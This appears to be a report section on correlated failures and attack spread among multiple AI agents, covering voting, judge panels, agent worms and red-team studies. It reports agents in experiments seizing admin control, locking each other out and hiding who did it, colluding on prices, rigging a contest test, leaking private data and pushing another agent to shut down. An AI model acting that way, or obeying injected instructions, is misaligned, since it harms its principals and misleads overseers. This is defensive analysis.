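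The researchers then ran all 27 student programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. At least three programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 cases, and eight failed on two of them.

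Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The researchers found no common fault that was confined to one university. They thought the specification was sound, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

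### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had used a casual process, that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They expected a rigorous process to eliminate most of the faults.

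Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the experiment. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, compared with 27% in the one UCLA experiment with a published average, though its test cases may have been unusually hard. Their critics' most recent study had counted identical faults in the programs' code but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. That study's specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

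The strongest evidence in Knight and Leveson's reply came from a NASA-led group that included one of their critics. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, because the critics had no comparable experiment in which a better process made failures independent.

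They had shown that independence failed for one problem, which was a narrower conclusion than many people assumed. They never said that voting was useless. In their experiment, three programs voting together failed on average in about 40 cases per million, about 17 times fewer than the 700 for a single program. But three independent programs with the same average failure rate would have failed in only one or two cases per million.

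This difference matters most when the reliability target is very strict. Knight and Leveson explain that US aviation rules in practice allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take about three billion hours without a failure. Multiplying the failure rates of several programs could replace such a test only if the programs failed independently, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption at this level either.

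### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI agents. Combinations of five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, the count was 419, compared with an expected three.

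Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several agent products. Among programs that had failed at least once, Ron and colleagues found that 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent product failed on exactly the same cases, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different products. Changing the product therefore reduced the share of exact matches only from 65% to 55%.

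The researchers also tried every possible group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that the approach is useful. However, one program skews the averages. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and voting works very well against a single bad program because the other two outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, because a group fails whenever two of its members have the same fault. The failure count at the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419.

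### How similar are models' mistakes?

Giving many models the same questions is a more direct test than programs of whether they solve problems in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with three datasets.

| Data | Models | Items | Agreement when both models are wrong | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |
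| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| CVs matched to job descriptions | 20 | 1,800 pairs | not applicable (ratings) | – |

On the third set, Kim and colleagues compared the models' ratings with people's and again found that the models' errors were correlated. The errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

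The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. That rate is all that matters when checking agents can only approve or reject, because two wrong answers are then always the same. Accuracy also makes overall agreement harder to interpret, since two good models will agree most of the time by being right. If two models whose errors are independent each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, they will agree on 82% of them (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong).

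*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that removes this effect. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two models above agreed on 91% of questions, the score would be (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

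The two studies agree, but they are not independent, because both use data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so if the trend has continued, current models will be more alike. One recent result suggests they are. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

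A further problem can arise when one agent checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. In one case, a judge marked a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a more capable model from another developer as 67% correct. In the accounts office, a checking agent might be too lenient with a reading agent built on a similar model, because it would be likely to make the same mistakes itself.

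### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how this similarity affects a panel. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models are wrong on exactly the same items. The average across all pairs was 0.39.

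Under a standard formula from survey statistics, k judges with an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. For the nine judges, whose average correlation is 0.391, that is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. In three further tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

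The correlation also helps check whether the invented beta of one half was reasonable. If two agents each miss a share p of bad invoices, and their misses have correlation φ, both miss a share p² + φp(1 − p). The accounts office's 2.56% corresponds to a correlation of 0.49, within the 0.16 to 0.60 range that Kohli measured for individual pairs. At the average of 0.39, both agents would miss about 2.1% of bad invoices, eight times the rate if their misses were independent. This is only a rough guide, because the judges were wrong about a third of the time on sentences chosen partly because people disagree about them. Agents that make fewer mistakes on clearer material could have a different correlation.

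### Does mixing developers help?

Using models from different developers seems to reduce shared failures only slightly. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. In the accounts office, that difference would reduce the share of bad invoices that both agents miss from about 2.3% to 2.1%. The difference is uncertain because the test included only two same-developer pairs, but the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers.

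A company would do better to measure how often two agents miss the same bad invoices than to choose agents by brand. About 1.0% of bad invoices would get past both agents in the least correlated pair from Kohli's test, and about 3.1% would get past both in the most correlated pair. These figures assume that the correlations hold for invoices, so the company would have to run both agents on the same bad invoices and count the ones that both approve. It would need many bad invoices, because shared misses are rarer than single ones.

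Mixing developers also makes a faulty update or an outage at one developer less likely to disable both agents, and a forger who has bought a copy of one model to practise on still has to get past another. However, the operator must trust a second supplier and take a new measurement whenever either model changes. Running several models also multiplies the computing cost. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct, the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, at three times the computing cost.

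Majority voting can even be less accurate than the best single model, because weaker models outvote stronger ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting provides no way to tell which one.

These disappointing results are about majority votes, and the accounts office doesn't have to use one. If either agent can block a payment, the pair can't miss more bad invoices than the better agent would miss alone. But the pair will also wrongly reject more bills, and someone has to review those. Disagreement between models is also informative. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, and when they weren't, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A company could pay the bills on which its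 agents agree and send the rest to a person. But the judges were still wrong 9% of the time when they agreed, and they disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, so on material that hard a person would review most of the work.

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for shared causes of failure and redesign the system to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make their spare parts fail differently. In the accounts office, the clearest shared cause is the record that the reading agent prepared. Both checking agents read it, whichever models they use, so if the reading agent has copied the wrong amount, both will judge the wrong amount. Giving one of them the original email would remove that cause, but would also expose that agent to whatever the sender wrote. A phone call to the supplier, on a number already in the register, would depend on neither the email nor a language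 model.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Combining agents can also create a danger that none of them poses alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied whether someone could misuse two models together when each was safe by itself. According to a summary by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, a pair of models completed harmful coding tasks 43% of the time, while each alone completed less than 3%.

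No method of combining the separate failure rates would have predicted this. If the two models had only been separate chances to succeed, their combined success rate could not have exceeded 6%, however correlated they were. It reached 43% because each model contributed something the other lacked. The models are now old, and the exact figure probably doesn't apply to current ones, but the reasoning still does. The three researchers concluded that even a perfectly aligned model could enable misuse without producing a harmful output, and that developers should test models in combination.

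Agents can also fail together by combining their permissions. Suppose the checking agent can read the company's confidential purchase prices but can't contact anyone outside, and a new correspondence agent can email suppliers but can't read the prices. Each would pass a test for leaking prices, because neither can leak them alone. Once the checking agent starts explaining its rejections to the correspondence agent, the two together can send a supplier the price that a competitor charges. The threat model therefore has to list what the agents can do together, and the company has to update that list whenever it connects another agent.

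## How a compromise spreads from agent to agent

An attacker who controls one agent can also use its connections to reach others. An agent is compromised when it follows an attacker's instructions instead of its principal's. Suppose a hostile invoice compromises the reading agent, which then puts a misleading sentence in the remarks field of its record. The checking agent receives only this record, from one of the company's own agents. It acts on the sentence and may repeat it in the approval it sends to the paying agent, so a single invoice can influence all three agents.

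Designers often make it easier for a compromise to spread by treating messages between agents as safe. The accounts office's mail server checks emails from outside, but nothing checks the queue. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Injected instructions succeeded in 31% of attempts when they arrived in a message from another agent, and in 19% when they arrived as user input. The attack texts differed between the two routes, so misplaced trust may explain only part of the gap.

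Harmful text can also outlast the conversation that introduced it. An agent may save the text in its own memory or in a document that others read, where it can influence an agent that starts work weeks later. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated communities in which every person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants were linked only by the files their users exchanged. In one run with 30 assistants, a single file kept compromising new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing one assistant's memory would not have ended the outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the same text from the next file.

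### Worms that need no software flaw

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The Morris worm of 1988 got into computers through a memory error in one program, a debugging feature in another and weak passwords, and it spread across the early internet within hours. Classic worms like this depend on specific weaknesses, usually software flaws, and can no longer get into a machine once engineers fix the flaw on it.

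An agent worm is a piece of text that spreads when an agent follows the instructions in it and copies it into something another agent reads. The worm relies on prompt injection, and Wang and Saxena (2026) point out in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that no patch removes this weakness. Defences only make each step less likely to succeed.

Researchers first demonstrated such worms in simulations in 2024. Morris II spread between email assistants that retrieved old messages while writing new ones, and leaked data from each assistant it reached. Prompt Infection passed from agent to agent within a single team. Agent Smith started with one doctored image in one agent's memory and reached almost all of a simulated population of up to a million agents that chatted in pairs. The models in these simulations are long out of date, but the problem remains. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI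 reported in September 2026 that self-copying injections had emerged while it was training its models to resist attacks, though it saw no effects outside simulated tools.

A compromised agent can also do damage through agents it never takes over. If it writes a false price into the company's purchase history, the checking agent will approve an inflated bill because the bill matches the history. Wang and Saxena describe the same effect in markets, where one compromised agent's sales lower a price and other traders then sell for sensible reasons. Isolating compromised agents does not stop this spread, because the remaining agents are responding correctly to what they read. The company would need a control on the shared record, such as a note of who wrote each entry.

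### When an outbreak dies out

The textbook model of early spread is a branching process. Suppose a compromised agent's output reaches k other agents, and each of them becomes compromised with probability q. The first agent then compromises kq others on average, and each of those agents compromises another kq on average. The spread dies out if kq is below 1, because each round is smaller on average than the one before, but it can keep growing if kq is above 1.

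With k = 5 and q = 10%, kq is 0.5. The expected number of compromised agents, including the first, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The first agent compromises no others in 59% of cases (0.9^5).

With k = 5 and q = 30%, kq is 1.5, and the average number of newly compromised agents reaches about 58 in the tenth round. The spread can still stop, because the first agent has a 17% chance (0.7^5) of compromising no others, and later agents can also fail to pass the compromise on.

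The chance of an outbreak is 1 − s, where s is the probability that the spread from one compromised agent eventually dies out. The spread dies out only if each of the agent's k readers either escapes compromise, with probability 1 − q, or is compromised and starts a line that itself dies out, with probability qs. So s is the smallest solution of s = (1 − q + qs)^k between 0 and 1. For k = 5 and q = 30%, s is about 32%, so the chance of an outbreak is about 68%. For k = 5 and q = 10%, the only solution in that range is s = 1, so the spread always dies out.

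Wang and Saxena applied this equation to several models from earlier in 2026. They set q to each model's failure rate on LivePI, a prompt injection benchmark.

| Model | Rate used as q | Smallest k at which spread can grow | Chance of an outbreak, k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 10 | 0% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 4 | 57% | 95% | over 99% |
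| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 4 | 67% | 97% | over 99% |

Only the product kq determines whether spread can grow, so making agents ten times more resistant does not help if the company also gives each message ten times as many readers. In the accounts office, k is small because each of the three original agents passes its work to one recipient. But if the correspondence agent sent a notice to 400 suppliers whose own agents read their mail, a compromised notice would compromise four of those agents on average, even with q at 1%.

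The model covers only the early stage of an outbreak. It assumes that every agent reached is new, that the agents' failures are independent, and that nobody repairs a compromised agent. Repair can greatly reduce the number of compromised agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes a k of 5 and uses attack success rates of 40% to 84% in its projection, so each compromised agent initially compromises 2.0 to 4.2 others. If operators detect and clean 5% of compromised agents in each cycle, even the population running the most resistant model settles at about 95% compromised. Under the same equations, cleaning half of them each cycle would lower that to about 37%.

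### Why tests of single agents cannot supply k or q

Wang and Saxena call their values of q upper reference points, because an agent that obeys an injected instruction may still fail to pass it on. Their figures come from tests of one agent at a time, which do not measure k either. The number of agents that read a message depends on who has access to the forum, folder or queue where it ends up. Some agents also choose their own recipients.

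*Share-Borne AI Virus* shows how much the network contributes. When a clean assistant opened a file that carried the hostile text, it adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time if it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and every time if it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A test of a single assistant could measure that. But across the four models in the study, only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants opened carried the text, and this share depended on what other assistants had written and whose files people happened to read. In the larger simulations, each assistant compromised early on went on to compromise 1.3 to 2.1 others. (The main experiments also relied on an outside service run by the attacker, which a company could block by restricting the addresses its assistants may contact.)

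Even a correct average of k can mislead. In the same simulations, 53% of the compromised assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten agents write only to their own principals and the tenth writes to 50 other agents. The average k is 5, and with q at 30% the average agent still compromises 1.5 others. But an attacker who starts with a random agent has only about a 6% chance of causing an outbreak, compared with 68% if every agent wrote to exactly five others. Starting with one of the well-connected agents raises the chance to 59%. To estimate the risk, the company therefore needs to know which agents have many readers and which of those an outsider can contact.

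q depends on the receiving agent's model, its instructions and what it is doing. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted an ideology in one agent and recorded whether it spread through a team of six writing software. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on three of the models tested, but three other models were immune. Agents without a task or an established identity were more susceptible, and harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost totally immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited", though they expect larger and more capable systems to strain these protections more.

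Their results also show that a compromise can spread at one step and fail at the next. When the planted agent could contact only one teammate, which in turn could contact the rest, ideologies that had spread well in a fully connected team mostly failed at the second step. A chain can break, for example, because agents summarise and rephrase what they pass on, so an instruction to repeat something may get lost. But rephrasing can also help an attacker if an agent turns a suspicious request into a convincing one.

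A team of agents can fall for an attack that each agent would resist alone. Wang and Saxena cite experiments in which hostile web content caused teams of GPT-4o agents to run an attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, even when no agent was susceptible on its own. Testing the agents separately would therefore have given a q of zero.

### Attacks on a live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes attacks on a working platform inside the company, where more than 100 agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. Each agent acted for a person and had its own instructions and memory. A timer activated it every few minutes, so it could post in a public forum, send private messages, schedule meetings, transfer money or trade goods without being prompted. By the time of the tests, the agents had built reputations and had weeks of past conversations.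 The platform's basic protections included a 30-minute delay between posts, limits on tool use and a voting system that restricted agents with low scores.

The researchers identified four network-level risks. An attack can spread from agent to agent, other agents can amplify a false claim, an attacker can capture the process agents use to check information, and the source of an attack can become invisible.

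One test of propagation began with a single malicious message sent to one agent in a group of six. Each agent disclosed private data and forwarded the message to another agent it chose. After six steps the message returned to the first agent, and it continued to circulate for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered over 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for.

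Each agent forwarded the message to just one other, so k was 1 and the number of newly compromised agents could not grow from one step to the next. The message kept going because it returned to agents it had already compromised, a possibility the branching model leaves out. If each agent had forwarded it to two others, and compliance had been the same, the number of newly compromised agents would have doubled at every step until the attack ran out of new agents.

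Six successes in a row are also weak evidence about q. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, q could plausibly be as low as 61%. At k = 1, such an attack would compromise fewer than three agents on average before it died out. Microsoft Research reports no repeat runs or success rates, so nobody can tell whether the six-agent chain was typical.

In the amplification test, the attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another on the forum and prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented evidence against the accused, and an agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. Most of the commenters apparently had no contact with the attacker. They treated the claim as credible because it was already popular, so removing the original poster probably would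 not have ended the discussion.

In the test of verification, the attacker controlled three agents that posed as independent auditors and vouched for one another. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party operates several identities that appear to be separate. Many of the agents the fake auditors approached complied. One named five of its real contacts and summarised its conversations with them, and another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. The victims had sought confirmation, but the attacker controlled everyone they asked. The same problem arises when two checking agents both read the reading agent's record. Some agents refused, saying that agreement proved nothing, but Microsoft Research doesn't say how many refused or complied.

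The fourth test involved an agent that held sensitive details about its principal. The attacker gave a second agent a plausible reason to ask for the details, and the second agent wrote its own, friendlier request. Over five messages, the attacker obtained the principal's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. The attacker never contacted the first agent, so that agent's records contained only a conversation with an ordinary fellow agent. An investigator would have needed both agents' message logs to find the attacker, and when the agents belong to different companies, neither company has both logs.

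A few agents became more cautious during the study without specific instructions. One wrote a post about privacy that became one of the most popular on the forum, and other agents later repeated its language while refusing attacks that had previously worked. Warnings can therefore spread through the same channels as attacks and lower q for the agents that read them. This fits the immunity that Papadopoulos and colleagues produced with a short warning. But Microsoft Research did not measure how much safer the network became, and the agents had learned from one team's attacks, so they may have learned to recognise only those. An attacker could also use the same channels to spread a false warning, as the accusation on the forum showed.

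### Two weeks in a laboratory

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran around the clock. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports the results as case studies. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a virtual machine and a lasting memory and could run commands, and the agents communicated through email and Discord.

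In the clearest example of spread, one agent had stored in its memory a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit. When the outsider added harmful rules, the agent refused to follow them about half the time, but after enough rewording it complied in every case. It removed people from the chat server and sent another agent manipulative emails intended to make that agent shut down. It also shared the rules with other agents without being asked. The link thus gave the outsider lasting influence over the first agent and possible access to others.

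In another case, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner and told the agent to publicise a false accusation against a named person. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, and within minutes several people were asking the researchers about it. The agents could also waste resources without spreading anything harmful. A researcher told two agents to keep answering each other, and they did so for about an hour before stopping.

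Other attacks failed. One researcher used hidden text, images and false claims of authority to try to make an agent broadcast hostile instructions to other agents, but the agent refused every time. Two agents also rejected an email from a researcher who posed as their owner and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But their reasoning was poor. They asked for confirmation through the account that was supposedly stolen, and each then treated the other's agreement as further support. If the account had really been stolen, the same check would have led them to trust the attacker.

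Shapira and colleagues tried to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. Their set-up was also unusually permissive, since it ignored the agent software's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. A company can use the cases as a list of things to test, but can't get a value for q from them. A company would not simply cut the connections between its agents, because those connections also let agents help each other. In the same study, one agent taught another how to download research papers, and the two worked out together why the method failed on the second agent's machine.

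### Four defences in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy measured how well defences work in a more controlled setting. Their system had a coordinating agent and five specialists, and they attacked it through 14 routes, using 50 texts for each. They ran every attack on three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three success rates.

They then added four defences. Each message between agents carried a digital signature and a record of its origin. Filters inspected everything that entered or left an agent. Each agent could use only the tools its role required, and a separate monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication.

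| Where the attack entered | Instructions to the agents as the only defence | All four defences |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Output of tools, such as retrieved documents | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinating agent | 28% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the rows by the number of routes gives 31.2% for the undefended system but 3.2% for the defended one, and they do not explain the discrepancy. Either figure is a large improvement, and the drawbacks were modest. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds, and the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* reports a similar drop, from 24.0% to 3.7% over 2,200 attacks on one research agent. It also reports that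 each attack affected fewer stages of the agent's work.

The rates for messages between agents measure how often a single attack made an agent exceed its role. An agent can do that without passing anything on, so the rates can't serve as q. If they could, spread would have needed at least four readers per message before the defences and 84 afterwards. The study also covers only one system, built by its two authors, with far fewer agents than the platform Microsoft Research attacked.

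The attack texts were also fixed, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better. Nasr and colleagues' success against 12 published defences suggests that the difference could be large. Limits on tools should resist adaptive attacks best, because software outside the model enforces them and no wording can change them. The filter is a classifier, so an attacker can search for text that it misses.

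Signatures seem to have had the largest effect on messages between agents, where they cut the success rate from 31% to 2.8% on their own. This is surprising, because a signature proves who sent a message but not that its contents are sound. A signature would stop an intruder from putting a forged record in the accounts office's queue. But if a hostile invoice had misled the reading agent, the false record would carry that agent's genuine signature, and the checking agent would accept it.

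## Harm that arises without an attacker

Attack trees and the STRIDE categories mostly describe what an adversary might do, so both can miss harm that nobody intends.

Suppose a supplier's agent bills a company's accounts office for €4,000 but leaves out the order number. The checking agent rejects the bill, and the correspondence agent asks for a corrected copy. Meanwhile, a clerk finds the order number and approves the original. The supplier's agent then sends the corrected copy under a new invoice number, as its own rules require. The order stays open in the company's records until the end of the month, so the checking agent approves the copy. The gateway blocks invoices that the company has already paid, but it identifies them by number, so it lets the copy through and the company pays twice.

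This is an emergent failure, in which interactions between agents cause harm although nobody attacked an agent and no agent broke down. An attack tree can't estimate what the failure would cost an attacker, because there is no attacker. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal it either. The checking agent was right to reject a bill with no order number and, by its own records, right to approve one that matched an open order.

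### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures between agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination happens when agents have compatible goals but still get in each other's way, as in the double payment. Conflict happens when their goals differ and their efforts leave the group worse off. For example, one of the company's agents might want to pay early to earn discounts while another wants to hold on to cash, so each keeps changing the payment dates the other has set. Collusion happens when agents cooperate even though people need them to compete or to check each other.

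The report also gives seven risk factors that make these failures more likely or more serious. The accounts-office examples are invented.

| Risk factor | Meaning | In the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things | The checking agent can't see the clerk's approval |
| Network effects | The pattern of connections changes what the group does | A mistake in the shared supplier register reaches every agent |
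| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour | The company keeps whichever checking agent clears bills fastest, which favours lenient ones |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a loop | Late payments prompt reminders, and handling the reminders delays more payments |
| Commitment and trust problems | Agents can't make promises that others can rely on | A supplier's agent refuses a discount for early payment because it can't be sure of the payment |
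| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | The checking and correspondence agents can together reveal confidential prices |
| Multi-agent security | Groups give attackers new openings | An intruder puts a forged record in the queue |

Only the last factor is mainly about attackers, so a threat model that starts with an adversary could easily miss the other six.

### The flash crash of 2010

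The best-known real example comes from financial markets. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two US market regulators, published their findings that September.

The investigators' account centres on a large fund that used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund set the program to aim to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised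 the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. Prices steadied after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

The investigators also pointed to an anxious market and to firms that stopped trading when their systems detected unusual prices. They did not conclude that high-frequency traders had started the fall or that a malfunctioning program had caused it. Kirilenko and colleagues analysed the trading records separately and found that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash, though their response had made prices more volatile.

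In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but stopping him would not have removed the loop in which selling raised trading volume and higher volume sped up selling.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

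The programs in the flash crash followed fixed rules, whereas agents can interpret their instructions and talk to each other. These abilities could help them avoid such failures or give them new ways to cause harm. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments on this question, including one about conflict.

Three copies of a Claude model had to convert the same Python server program into three different programming languages, one each. At first, none of them knew about the others. They had four hours and administrator access to the machine they shared. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

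With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, cut off each other's access and hid who had caused the damage. Some runs ended in a truce. Others ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. The rest never reached a settlement.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in.

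The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. If the machine had been running a company's website, customers might have noticed the fight long before the truce. Anthropic also warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

A truce can also fail the people who gave the instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their tasks. This settled the conflict, but two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, and none had agreed to a contest.

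Stricter permissions would have prevented much of the damage, since an agent without administrator powers can't lock out another. But someone with authority over all three tasks would still have had to decide which language to use.

### Sellers that stop competing

Collusion is harder to notice than conflict because the agents appear to be getting along. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could exchange private messages, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

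Prices that stay well above cost suggest collusion. Equal prices alone don't, because sellers who undercut each other down to cost also end up with equal prices. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) took this into account when measuring collusion among three agents selling identical goods that cost them 10 each. The cheapest seller won the sale. The agents could message each other, but their instructions didn't mention coordination. A run counted as collusion if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more.

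Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, with five runs each. Collusion appeared in one run with basic instructions, in none when the agents were also advised to value long-term returns, and in three when they were given a patient, reward-seeking persona as well. The researchers think the persona encouraged collusion, but with five runs per condition, the differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment still shows that agents can end up with high prices without anyone asking them to coordinate.

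If the accounts office asked three suppliers' agents for quotes and all three quoted too much, every later check would pass. The invoice would match the order, the account would be in the register and the amount would be what the company had agreed to pay. Someone would have to compare the quotes with prices elsewhere to detect the problem.

### Groups that overlook what one member knows

A company might ask several agents to discuss a decision, hoping that each will contribute something different. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts available to all four agents favoured the worse option. The facts showing that the other option was better were split among them, so the group could choose well only if the agents shared their information and took each other's contributions seriously.

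A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models only 17–36% of the time, over 400 runs per model. Most of these groups did worse than a coin toss because the facts their members had in common favoured the wrong choice.

Telling agents to give more weight to dissenters might help here, but it would also help a dishonest agent. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, a study on Apple's research site, identifies a similar trade-off. Teams tended to average the views of experts and non-experts, and larger teams did so more. Averaging led to worse decisions, but it also made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead. Anthropic argues that a single level of trust cannot solve both problems. People rely on institutions such as courts, peer review and reputation to decide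 whom to believe, and agents have few equivalents.

Huang and colleagues also looked for conformity. In one experiment, seven agents searched popular news sources that carried a false story, while three checked specialist sources that corrected it. A summarising agent then gave a verdict, which was wrong in six of ten runs. The researchers suggest that it followed the majority, but in four of the six wrong verdicts, more agents had judged the story fake than true. The summarising agent may instead have given too much weight to the story's popularity and the prestige of the outlets.

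A second experiment is better evidence of conformity. A moderator had to choose between two remedies for a faulty phone. Analysts favoured one, and engineers favoured the other, which was correct. The moderator's final choice was wrong in six of eight runs with seven analysts and three engineers, but in only one of eight with three analysts and seven engineers.

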